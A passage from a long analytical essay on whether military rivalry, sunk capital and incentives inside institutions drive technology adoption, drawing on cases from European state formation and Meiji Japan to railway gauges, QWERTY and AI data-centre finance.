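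For a British example, Dafoe drew on the historian Thomas Hughes. He said that local power stations had suited British ideas of democracy until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and the country moved towards a national grid. But in 1926, in peacetime, Parliament had already created a board to build the grid, which suggests that cost mattered even without a military crisis.

People created the rivalry between societies, and if it has weakened before, they might weaken it further. No single country can end it by refusing to compete, but countries could agree to limit it. Two countries that both banned power looms would not fall behind each other, and Dafoe argues that global coordination would let humanity deploy AI only as far as was safe. But each country would gain by breaking such an agreement, and a third country that never signed it would also gain.

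## Military competition among states: does rivalry force adoption?

On Dafoe's account, a country that bans power looms will eventually either drop the ban out of fear or lose a war to a neighbour that has dropped its own. Rivalry could also end the ban through bargaining. The government might need money for its army, and merchants might agree to pay higher taxes in return for seats in a parliament, where they vote to allow the looms.

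Conquest, fear and bargaining can all lead a town to adopt the same looms, but only bargaining gives people something in return. The three also leave different evidence. Conquered states cease to exist, fear is evident in what ministers said and when they acted, and bargaining is evident in the rights that taxpayers and soldiers obtained.

### How war changed European states

The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Some joined others by marriage or agreement, but so many disappeared that selection among them could have mattered. States seldom disappear today. Selection may have favoured sovereign territorial states over rivals such as leagues of trading cities. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, links these states' standard weights and measures, and similar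 economic reforms, to a greater capacity to wage war.

Inferring too much from the states that survived is risky. The blogger criticalmaas accepts in *No True Scotland* that early farming states tended to outcompete their pastoralist neighbours, but warns of survivorship bias. At the end of the Bronze Age, for example, several states fell to the Sea Peoples, who lacked those states' technology. Heldring (2025) similarly finds in *Historical Government* that government developed through innovation and frequent collapse rather than evolving steadily towards modern bureaucracy.

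Tilly is better known for his account of bargaining. It begins like a story told by Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, in which armed men stop looting producers and offer them protection in return for regular payments. Tilly added that as war became more expensive, rulers needed more from people who could hide their goods, run away or revolt. Russian rulers had little trade to tax, so they relied heavily on force and bound peasants to the land. In the Dutch Republic, rulers had to negotiate because merchants could move their wealth. Over several centuries, Europeans who supplied taxes, loans and recruits obtained assemblies, courts, and eventually pensions and votes.

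In Tilly's account, hardly anyone set out to build a modern state. This helps explain how institutions adjust to new technology without anyone copying a rival's. But the terms of a ruler's bargain with his subjects depend on what he needs from them. A king who can pay for his wars with silver from a colony has less reason to call a parliament.

Later work has questioned how far foreign rivals drive this process. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders always face rivals at home, so they try to maximise their resources whatever the level of external competition. It also argues that international competition produces larger, more centralised states where states are densely packed, but larger, less centralised empires where they are sparse. Allies also affect how states respond to military pressure. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and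 Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to such pressure after 1945 by lowering taxes at first and spending more on social programmes, and taxes rose only in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes quickly but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions.

### Two centuries of adoption

The broadest test of whether rivalry speeds up adoption is Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, and measured how fast the amount of each technology per person grew in each country each year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country replacing telegrams with telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

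To measure competition, they averaged each state's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If *s* is a state's average share and *n* is the number of states, then:

Concentration = √[(sum of *s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The score is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. For example, if one of four states has 70% of the power and the others have 10% each, the score is 0.6. Milner and Solstad expected adoption to be faster when the score was low, because governments would then face more potential challengers.

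They explained the link with a model in which a government weighs the support of groups that want a new technology against that of groups that would lose from it. A greater risk of conflict gives the government its own reason to favour adoption. It also weakens the opposition, since a military defeat would hurt the owners of an old industry along with everyone else.

The estimated effect is large. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption sped up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At those rates, the amount of a technology per person doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. The estimate hardly changed when Milner and Solstad controlled for wars, civil wars, democracy, the use of the technology in other countries (weighted by distance), military spending nearby and GDP per person. Past concentration also helped predict later adoption, but not vice versa.

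This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the main model's 82,567 observations. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the data contain fewer than 190 separate readings of competition, and readings from consecutive years are similar. The model's standard errors account for correlation between observations of the same technology in the same country, but not for other events that affected the whole world in the same year, so they probably make the estimate look too precise. When Milner and Solstad used one worldwide average per year, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. Adding the world's average level of democracy reduced the estimated effect of concentration by about a third.

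Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* also makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to fear. The estimate grew by about 20% when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in war, but it grew even more when they left out transport other than railways, even though trucks, ships and aircraft are plainly useful in war. Rising military spending nearby, a more direct sign of danger, had a much smaller effect than concentration did. A typical change in that spending had an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

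Milner and Solstad also suggest that a few dominant states can more easily agree to keep technology from everyone else, whereas more countries compete to sell it when power is spread out. Adoption might therefore speed up partly because technology is easier to buy.

Their case study of Swedish railways offers better evidence of the role of fear. By 1853, Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and other opponents warned that railways might spread cholera. When the Crimean War broke out, it alarmed politicians in Stockholm even though Sweden was not fighting in it, and parliament soon agreed to pay for railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. Politicians had known for years that railways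 could move troops, so the change came from a new sense of danger. However, railways would also cut freight rates by more than half, so fear helped overcome opposition to a technology that was useful anyway.

### War and the size of states

In a 2013 paper, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated the spread of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. In the simulation, cavalry and other military technologies spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense. Societies fought their neighbours, and the losers could adopt the winners' institutions for holding large groups together. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states arose, but only 16% when the researchers removed the spread of military technology.

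This is an impressive fit for a simple model, but it does not show that war was the cause. The routes that carried horses and chariots also carried trade, crops and ideas. In 2022, Turchin and another team tested 17 possible causes of social complexity against a database of several hundred past societies. The best explanation combined productive farming with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. However, the team measured what military technology societies had, not how badly war threatened them.

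In a 2015 paper, the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that greater military pressure could have opposite effects on different states. They modelled European rulers deciding whether to build a central tax system after gunpowder armies and new fortresses had made money more important to winning wars. A ruler with a fairly united country could raise more money by centralising, but a ruler whose provinces had their own laws and privileges would have to spend far more to centralise.

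Suppose a central tax office costs 5 in a united country and 20 in a divided one, and the resulting military advantage is worth 12. Only the united country will build it, and the divided country will stop competing and fall further behind. If war becomes so expensive that the advantage is worth 25, both will build the office, if the divided country has survived. Gennaioli and Voth argued that Europe followed roughly this course, with strong states pulling away from weak ones at first and the remaining states all raising their capacity later. Poland-Lithuania, where nobles kept the central government weak, disappeared between 1772 and 1795 when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves.

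Rivalry did not force every government to adopt what its rivals had, because a ruler who expected to lose anyway had little reason to pay for reform.

### Why armies electrified slowly

Even a government that wants a new technology may not be able to use it, especially if it is a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy and keep improving. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that such technologies affect armies broadly, slowly and partly through the civilian economy.

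In the 1880s and 1890s, writers expected electricity to produce terrible new weapons, including destructive rays. Armies and navies instead used it in searchlights, telephones, radios and systems for aiming ships' guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, which helped American industry build more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War.

Engineers had a practical dynamo by 1866, but even the leading armed forces did not make wide use of important electrical equipment until shortly before the First World War. The United States Navy could have begun using radio in 1899, but took another 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers opposed it because it threatened their authority at sea. The armed forces also struggled to keep skilled workers. An electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

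Russia shows the limits of military demand. Its armed forces trained scientists, sponsored research, subsidised electrical firms and became good at making electric mines. But Russia had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt its communications, so the Germans learned its marching orders. They took about 100,000 Russians prisoner. Britain, which had a much stronger electrical industry, used radio and electrical gun control effectively during the war.

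To test whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new technology, Ding and Dafoe compared its submarines with Britain's. Submarines needed a narrower set of skills, and the gap between the two countries was smaller. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight in 1916–17. The comparison supports their argument, though it rests on only two countries and a rough measure of success.

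Their findings complicate each route by which rivalry could spread a technology. A government that fears its rivals can order radios but still lack the engineers to run them. A state that adopts a technology slowly may not be conquered for decades, because the military advantage takes so long to appear. A government that wants to catch up must therefore encourage the technology in civilian life, where adoption depends on many firms and workers who aren't thinking about war.

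### Japan with and without rivals

Dafoe's main case is Tokugawa Japan's retreat from firearms, a story best known from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and warlords soon used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control in 1600, the new government restricted gunmaking, and orders dwindled. Perrin stressed that the samurai valued the sword and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior.

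Historians have challenged this account. In a review of Perrin's book, Conrad Totman argued that the Japanese had stopped fighting wars more than they had rejected guns. David Howell later showed that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and in some areas they may have had more guns than the samurai. Japan therefore kept its guns but did little to improve them.

Rivalry was largely absent during this period. The shogunate made regional lords spend much of their time in the capital and limited their castles, and no foreign power tried to invade for more than two centuries. The case fits what Dafoe's theory predicts for a country without serious rivals, but it does not show a society resisting competition. The whole 250 years should not be counted as a delay before competition took effect, because there was little competition for most of that time.

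The threat became real when American steamships arrived in 1853. British warships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and a Western squadron destroyed the coastal guns of the Chōshū domain in 1864. Leaders in both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners by force and bought modern weapons. In 1868 they helped overthrow the shogunate. The new Meiji government, whose slogan was "rich country, strong army", abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a new land tax in 1873, and ended the samurai's stipends in 1876.

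This is probably the clearest case of a state adopting technologies and institutions out of fear. It also partly answers Chibber's doubt that rulers would copy rivals if doing so put their own power at risk. The shogun's government had begun to buy Western weapons, but its domestic enemies carried out the most drastic reforms after the foreign threat had weakened the government.

Japan's response was not automatic, though. Qing China faced similar pressure and had lost two wars to Western powers by 1860. Yet in 1877, Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway, which foreigners had built near Shanghai, and tore it up. China lost a war to Japan in 1895. Spruyt notes in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that states outside Europe generally developed under strong external pressure and much faster than European states had. The comparison of Japan and China suggests that such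 pressure makes refusal more dangerous but does not ensure that a government will respond in time.

### Weapons that states gave up

Military rivalry does not always force states to adopt powerful weapons. In 1969, despite intense Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. Three years later, countries began signing a treaty that banned them. The competitive pressure to keep these weapons was weak because germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried that their own programme would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

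The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Here rivalry, or belief in it, overrode the agreement. American restraint is evidence that a state can give up a weapon its rival might keep, but it shows little about whether a state would do so if that left it much weaker.

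Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a country without them may be at the mercy of one that has them. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours and began work towards a bomb, but stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they relied for protection. In both cases, a stronger state overrode the effects of rivalry. As Milner and Solstad note, even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. South Africa differs because rivalry had weakened by the time it dismantled its six bombs around 1990. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region was fading, and its government was preparing for a political transition.

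The superpowers showed far less restraint with their own arsenals, which together reached tens of thousands of warheads by the 1980s. Nuclear history therefore suggests that powerful states can stop others from adopting a weapon more easily than they can restrain themselves. The Cold War also shows why the number of rivals is a poor measure of rivalry. Power was concentrated in two states, which would lower competition on Milner and Solstad's measure, but those two had strong reason to fear each other.

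### When the effective state is bad for people

If competition spreads whatever makes a state strong, people's lives depend partly on which kinds of state are strongest. Morgan MacInnes, Dafoe and colleagues develop this idea in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, quotes their conclusion that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

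MacInnes and colleagues argue that even a technology that seems beneficial can reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. Suppose a state that shares power widely can raise 100 units of military strength, because its citizens pay taxes and fight willingly, while a state run by a small elite can raise only 80. Then someone invents the telegraph, which helps everyone but especially officials who want to control distant provinces. The first state now raises 110 units and the second raises 130. Citizens of the first state can send messages faster, but their form of government has become a military disadvantage.

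Industrial war in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries required millions of soldiers and factory workers, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918. Older military technologies could have the opposite effect. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) describes a pattern in which military technologies that favour looters, such as mounted warfare, tend to produce monarchies.

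"Mandatory" is too strong for most of these cases. Tokugawa Japan went without better guns for two centuries, Qing China kept resisting railways after losing wars, and South Korea had no nuclear weapons of its own despite bordering an enemy. MacInnes and colleagues' argument is most convincing for a state that has strong rivals nearby, no powerful ally and a form of government that leaves it much weaker.

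In Tilly's more hopeful account, rulers granted rights because they needed people's money and service in war and could not easily get enough by force alone. That reason would weaken if a new technology let a ruler raise revenue and fight with far fewer people, yet foreign rivals would still give the ruler a reason to adopt it.

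## Sunk capital and lock-in: why technologies persist once built

Competitive pressure can disappear. Japan had no serious military rivals for most of the Tokugawa period, and a group of mills can agree to stop cutting prices. Suppose the mills around the weaving town do this ten years after the power looms arrive. Nobody would then undersell an owner who went back to hand weaving. But the power looms will probably keep running, because the owner still owes the bank for them and the steam engine, the younger workers have never woven by hand, and the old hand looms have been burned for firewood.

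### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, whose work on British power stations Dafoe drew on, called this technological momentum. He argued that people can shape a large technical system while it is new, but find it much harder to change once capital, skills and organisations have built up around it.

Hughes introduced the idea in 1969 with a German case. During the First World War, the chemical firm BASF learned to run chemical processes on a huge scale, and afterwards its engineers looked for other uses for their skills. One was hydrogenation, which turns coal into petrol. By 1931 the plant at Leuna was making 100,000 tons of petrol a year, but the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract to supply the Nazi government with synthetic petrol. Hughes thought the company badly wanted to save the plant, though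 he did not rule out other motives.

Hughes later applied the idea to electric power. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his main book, describes what builds up around a working system: engineers' specialised knowledge, factories that make the parts, and the fortunes of investors and banks.

Politics can make a large difference to a technology before sunk capital locks it in. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compared the power supply of Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply system. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home, at work and on the street. This fragmentation came from a series of laws Parliament had passed since 1882, not from faults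 in British engineering or equipment. The laws kept electricity supply within local boundaries, many of them medieval, so that local authorities could regulate it or take it over.

Hughes denied that momentum makes a system autonomous, because events can still slow or redirect it. The Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power, for example, and petrol shortages changed the design of cars. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds to his account later phases in which mature systems face opposition and may shrink.

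The word "momentum" also covers both movement and paralysis. The Leuna engineers were looking for new things to make, but The Society Pages objects that the word implies movement when the result is often paralysis, as when programmers have to build everything on top of old software. Ylikoski's warning about naming a process after its result applies here, since "momentum" does not explain why people keep a system going. Economists have proposed several reasons.

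### Why an outdated plant can survive

Suppose an old factory makes a product for 60 a unit, counting fuel, wages and repairs. A new factory would make it for 40, but building it would add 30 a unit in capital costs, for a total of 70. The owner would lose 10 a unit by replacing the old factory. Its original price makes no difference, because the owner cannot get that money back either way. The old factory survives until the total cost of a new one falls below 60 a unit.

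The owner is right to keep the factory, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with a bad project because they have already spent so much on it. Someone starting from nothing would be right to choose the new design, because another factory of the old type would also need capital. If that capital came to 30 a unit, the total would be 90, compared with 70 for the new type. An outdated design that nobody would build again can therefore still be the cheapest option for those who already have it.

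The protection applies only to money the owner can't recover. If the owner could sell the old machines for the equivalent of 12 a unit, keeping them would cost 72 a unit, and the owner would do better to sell them and build the new factory.

Economists call an outcome path dependent if it depends on past events as well as current conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert's *path dependence* describes durable equipment as the most trivial form, because its effect ends when the equipment wears out. That is fair, but the effect can matter politically until then. In the weaving town, power looms made a yard of cloth for 7 pence and hand looms for 10. Suppose that 2 of the 7 pence went on the looms and buildings. Before the mill was built, people who wanted to keep hand weaving had to make up a difference of 3 pence a yard. Afterwards they had to make up 5, because the mill's owner would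 keep weaving at any price above the running cost of 5 pence.

The investment also changes what the owner wants from politics. Before buying power looms, the reluctant owner would have lost nothing from a ban and might even have welcomed one. After the purchase, a ban would make the looms worthless while the debt remained, so an owner who once signed the weavers' petition now has a reason to oppose it.

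### When the parts have to fit together

Most of the world's railways keep the gauge, or width between the rails, that the engineer George Stephenson used in the 1830s, though none of the rails or carriages from that time are still in use. As track and carriages wear out, a railway almost never replaces both at once, so each replacement has to fit the equipment already there. Sharing a gauge with neighbouring lines also lets trains run straight through.

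This can produce lock-in, a state in which switching to an alternative costs more than any single actor would gain by it. Britain's small coal wagons, for example, were mocked by the economist Thorstein Veblen in 1915 but lasted until the government nationalised the railways and coal mines after the Second World War. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The historian Va Nee Van Vleck defended the small wagons because they let customers take coal in small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited.

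The wagons stayed in use for decades after the conditions that had made them sensible ended, and no rival forced anyone to keep them. A change of ownership and law then solved the problem fairly quickly. The wagons had therefore persisted partly because of property rights, which a government could change.

### How chance can settle the winner

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become locked in without being better than the alternative. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars are introduced without a rule about which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once enough drivers happen to use one side, everyone else joins them, since even a driver who prefers the other side would be foolish to use it.

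His model has two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Half of all adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. In a numerical version that Puffert adapts from Arthur's later work, someone who prefers A initially gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and someone who prefers B gets the reverse. Each adoption then adds 0.1 to that technology's value for the next person. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, the value added by its lead outweighs the initial preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on.

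Until then, A's lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and it takes 441 adoptions on average for one of them to get 21 ahead. But if the first ten people all prefer A, its chance of winning rises to about 74%. The result depends on the order in which people arrive, so knowing everyone's preferences would not be enough to predict it.

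The result depends on increasing returns. If each adoption instead makes a technology less attractive, as when the best sites for dams run out, any lead erodes and the two technologies share the market. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that lock-in can become more likely when adopters rationally anticipate others' choices. The belief that a technology is inevitable can therefore help make it so.

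In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so chance does not make the outcome inefficient. Arthur therefore added a case in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

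### The keyboard dispute

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone would profit from preventing this. Suppose a company owns B. It could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to choose B, the second slightly more than 5.7, and so on. After 20 adoptions B would be as good as A, and the company would have spent about 63 in total. After 90, it could charge each new customer up to 21 without losing them to A. But the company would have to own B and know in advance how much it would improve. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology, and Puffert adds that people seldom have such foresight about new products.

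The best-known test case is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued that it won partly because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was supposed to be faster, but hardly anyone switched.

Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the strongest claims for the Dvorak keyboard were dubious. They cited studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6%, and argued that retraining typists would never pay. Puffert thinks this conclusion stands, although Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, put the advantage at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis did not disprove David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards,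 but did not show that any had done so at the time.

Liebowitz and Margolis count an inferior technology as a market failure only if switching would be worth the cost. That is a sensible test for a government deciding whether to intervene. But technological autonomy concerns whether people can get the technology they collectively want, and they may be stuck with one they would not choose again even if switching would waste money. The keyboard is a minor example, since a 10% gain in typing speed would hardly change how anyone lives.

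### Parliament and the railway gauge

Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers later wanted a broader gauge, and the Great Western Railway adopted one. In 1845 a royal commission watched trials in which broad-gauge engines performed better, but it recommended Stephenson's gauge, which already had about seven times as much track as the broad gauge.

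Parliament then fixed the standard with the *Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846* (Irish Statute Book), which made it unlawful to build new passenger railways on any gauge except 4 feet 8½ inches in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland. The penalty was £10 a mile for every day the offending line remained, so a company with 50 miles of the wrong track would have owed £182,500 a year. Trains could not cross the Irish Sea, so the two islands lost little by having different gauges.

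Parliament's choice reinforced an early accident and spared capital that companies had already sunk. Existing railways could keep and repair track of any gauge, and a railway could use another gauge if its own Act specified one. The Great Western kept some of its broad-gauge track until 1892. Parliament could have chosen the broad gauge in 1846, but every mile of narrower track that companies had already laid made that choice more expensive.

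### Protection for the old technology

Sunk capital explains persistence much better than it explains first adoption. Before the town had any power looms, nobody had money tied up in them. The weavers had already put money into hand looms and years into training, and they couldn't recover either, so many had reason to go on weaving at lower pay. In the factory example, sunk capital kept the new design out until its total cost fell below 60. Hughes found the same obstacle in the career of Elmer Sperry, who invented a compass for steel ships. Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product it had invested heavily in, so he often had to start a company as well as invent a device.

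Lock-in can explain why a technology persists, but a different mechanism usually has to explain why people adopted it. Puffert reports the economist Robin Cowan's argument that the usual design for civilian nuclear reactors came from submarines. Governments rushed it into use during the Cold War, partly because rivalry between states gave political value to demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Engineers then gained so much experience with the design that it remained the rational choice for new reactors.

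Old capital can, however, influence how people use a new technology. In the 1920s many Americans expected electricity to move industry out of the cities. Henry Ford opened small water-powered factories in villages, including one where 17 men made screws and carburettor parts. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* argues that people with a stake in cities and large factories instead adapted electricity to their own purposes, using it for lifts, underground railways and the lighting of tall buildings, which packed more people into the same cities. Existing capital therefore helped to determine where electric motors were used, although it did not produce them.

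Lock-in is one reason to doubt that AI will follow a smooth path, and Jedlička includes it among the social mechanisms that could divert or reverse AI's spread. Existing software, offices and training could keep people working in older ways instead of adopting AI. Once data centres are built, they could likewise keep AI in use after an alternative appears.

### Data centres as sunk capital

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that in 2026 Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will for the first time together invest more than their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on leases, joint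 ventures and debt.

The Bank of England has warned that heavy borrowing to pay for AI investment adds to the risks facing the financial system. Debt gives banks and investment funds a stake in a data centre's success. It does not change whether a finished centre is worth running, because the payments are due either way.

A rough calculation shows how far prices could fall before an owner would switch the machines off. Suppose the equipment in the $41 billion campus lasts five years and the rest lasts 20. Capital then costs about $6.1 billion a year, before interest. Electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour would cost about $0.5 billion a year at full power. If staff and repairs cost the same amount, the campus has to earn about $7 billion a year to be worth building, but once it is built, $1 billion a year is enough to keep it running. The owner would rather accept a price cut of 80% than leave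 it idle. Bankruptcy might not close it either, since a new owner could buy the campus cheaply and run it at a profit.

Owners in this position have every reason to look for customers, and a government is one of the most useful. IG Farben did this with petrol. AI companies could seek public contracts or rules that encourage the use of AI, and argue that the economy now depends on their spending. Furman's results weaken that argument. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, and assuming that 75% of the extra investment went on imports, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. If the increases in investment and share prices both reversed, the model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. Furman stresses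 that this is only one model. It may understate the damage if losses on AI loans spread through the financial system, as the Bank of England fears they could.

Cheap computing attracts customers but doesn't compel them to buy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, partly in expectation of future demand, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If a data centre is underused, its owners and lenders bear the cost, not a law firm that prefers to work without AI. The law firm comes under pressure only through competition, if its rivals use the cheap computing to lower their fees.

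### How fast chips lose value

The rails and wheels that kept Stephenson's gauge in use into the twentieth century lasted for decades, but computer chips become outdated much faster. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period over which it spreads the cost of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These periods are accounting estimates, and a chip can stay useful for longer or lose most of its value much sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh counts obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the risks to investors.

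Scarce electricity can make it worthwhile to replace equipment that still works. In the factory example, the old plant survived because it cost 60 a unit to run, while a new one cost 70 a unit in total. Suppose old and new chips have these same costs per unit of computing, but the new ones do three times as much work with the same power connection. If the connection is worth 18 for each unit the old chips produce, it is worth only 6 for each unit the new ones produce. Including the connection, the old chips cost 78 a unit and the new ones 76, so the owner replaces the old ones. If power were plentiful, the owner might keep running them for years.

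If chips last about five years, the owner of a $41 billion campus has to decide about every five years whether to spend roughly another $27 billion on equipment. The old chips are nearly worthless by then, so sunk capital gives the owner little reason to make that purchase. The buildings and power connections last longer and lower the cost of staying in the business, but the owner can also use them for other kinds of computing. Lock-in among customers could outlast both the chips and the buildings, because a firm that has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its procedures around AI would find it expensive to go back.

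## Incentives inside institutions: adoption without rivals

Sunk capital can explain why power looms keep running after rivalry ends, but not why anyone buys them in the first place. If one company owned every mill in the country and a tariff kept out foreign cloth, nobody could undersell it, so it could go on weaving by hand indefinitely. Its managers might still buy power looms because doing so would benefit the managers themselves.

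If the looms cost the company £20,000 a year more than they save, each of its 2,000 shareholders would lose £10 a year. The manager in charge of the looms would get a larger department and a raise of £500 a year. So the manager has a good reason to push for them, but no single shareholder has much reason to object, because £10 is hardly worth a train journey to the annual meeting.

An organisation can adopt technology at a loss only if the person who decides gains from the decision, the people who pay for it can't easily see or stop it, and the organisation can afford the loss. A mill with tough rivals could not afford it for long. Competition therefore pushes firms towards technology that lowers their costs and limits how much technology managers can buy for their own benefit.

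### What managers and experts gain

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that large American corporations met these conditions. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that modern products required so many kinds of specialised knowledge that no owner or chief executive could judge the decisions alone. The Ford Mustang, for example, took three and a half years to prepare and needed $50 million of tooling. He concluded that power had passed to the technostructure, his term for everyone who contributes specialised knowledge to the company's decisions.

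In Galbraith's account, the technostructure needs enough profit to keep shareholders and bankers from interfering. Beyond that, it pursues growth and technical achievement. A growing company has more senior jobs to offer, and technical achievement brings engineers prestige and promotion. Advertising helps make customers want what the engineers have designed. A new machine can then spread because the people who understand it also advise the company on whether it needs one.

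Managers may also want a machine for the control it gives them. Noble found that numerical control prevailed partly because it took decisions away from machinists. Once such a system is in place, it can look like a success because managers come to judge the work by whatever the system measures, an effect Winner calls reverse adaptation.

But managers who are safe from outside pressure do not always want to expand. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied American manufacturers after some states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers, while productivity and profits fell. The protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. Their managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid trouble.

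This finding counts against Galbraith's argument, although the study measured plants rather than technologies, and takeovers are only one of the pressures on a manager. It suggests that protected managers can act on motives other than ambition. For example, a manager at the cloth monopoly who is five years from retirement may prefer to keep the same weavers and looms.

### Safety in following the standard

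Fear of blame can spread a technology even if nobody gains a larger department. Suppose a device meant to prevent accidents has no effect. After an accident, people will blame bad luck if the official in charge had bought the device, but if not, they will ask why. The official will therefore buy it, and each purchase makes it harder for other offices to explain not having one.

Electronic fetal monitoring, which continuously records a baby's heart rate during labour, may be an example. Hospitals began using it around 1970, and by 2002 American hospitals used it in about 85% of births. The alternative is for a midwife or nurse to listen at regular intervals. In 2017 Zarko Alfirevic and colleagues reviewed 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women for the medical research organisation Cochrane. Continuous monitoring halved the number of newborns who had seizures, but it did not clearly reduce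 deaths or cerebral palsy, and it raised the rate of caesarean births by about 60%.

Doctors often cite the fear of lawsuits as a reason to keep the monitors, because a printed record shows that someone was watching. This fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The monitors also reduce seizures, and hospitals save on staff because one nurse can watch several screens.

### Copying in order to look legitimate

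DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, an essay that the two sociologists first published in 1983, explained why organisations become alike even when the market does not force them to. They argued that the state and the professions had taken over from competition as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic. They described three processes:

- Coercive copying happens when an organisation depends on a government or funder that requires a practice.
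- Mimetic copying happens when an organisation is unsure what works and imitates others that seem successful.
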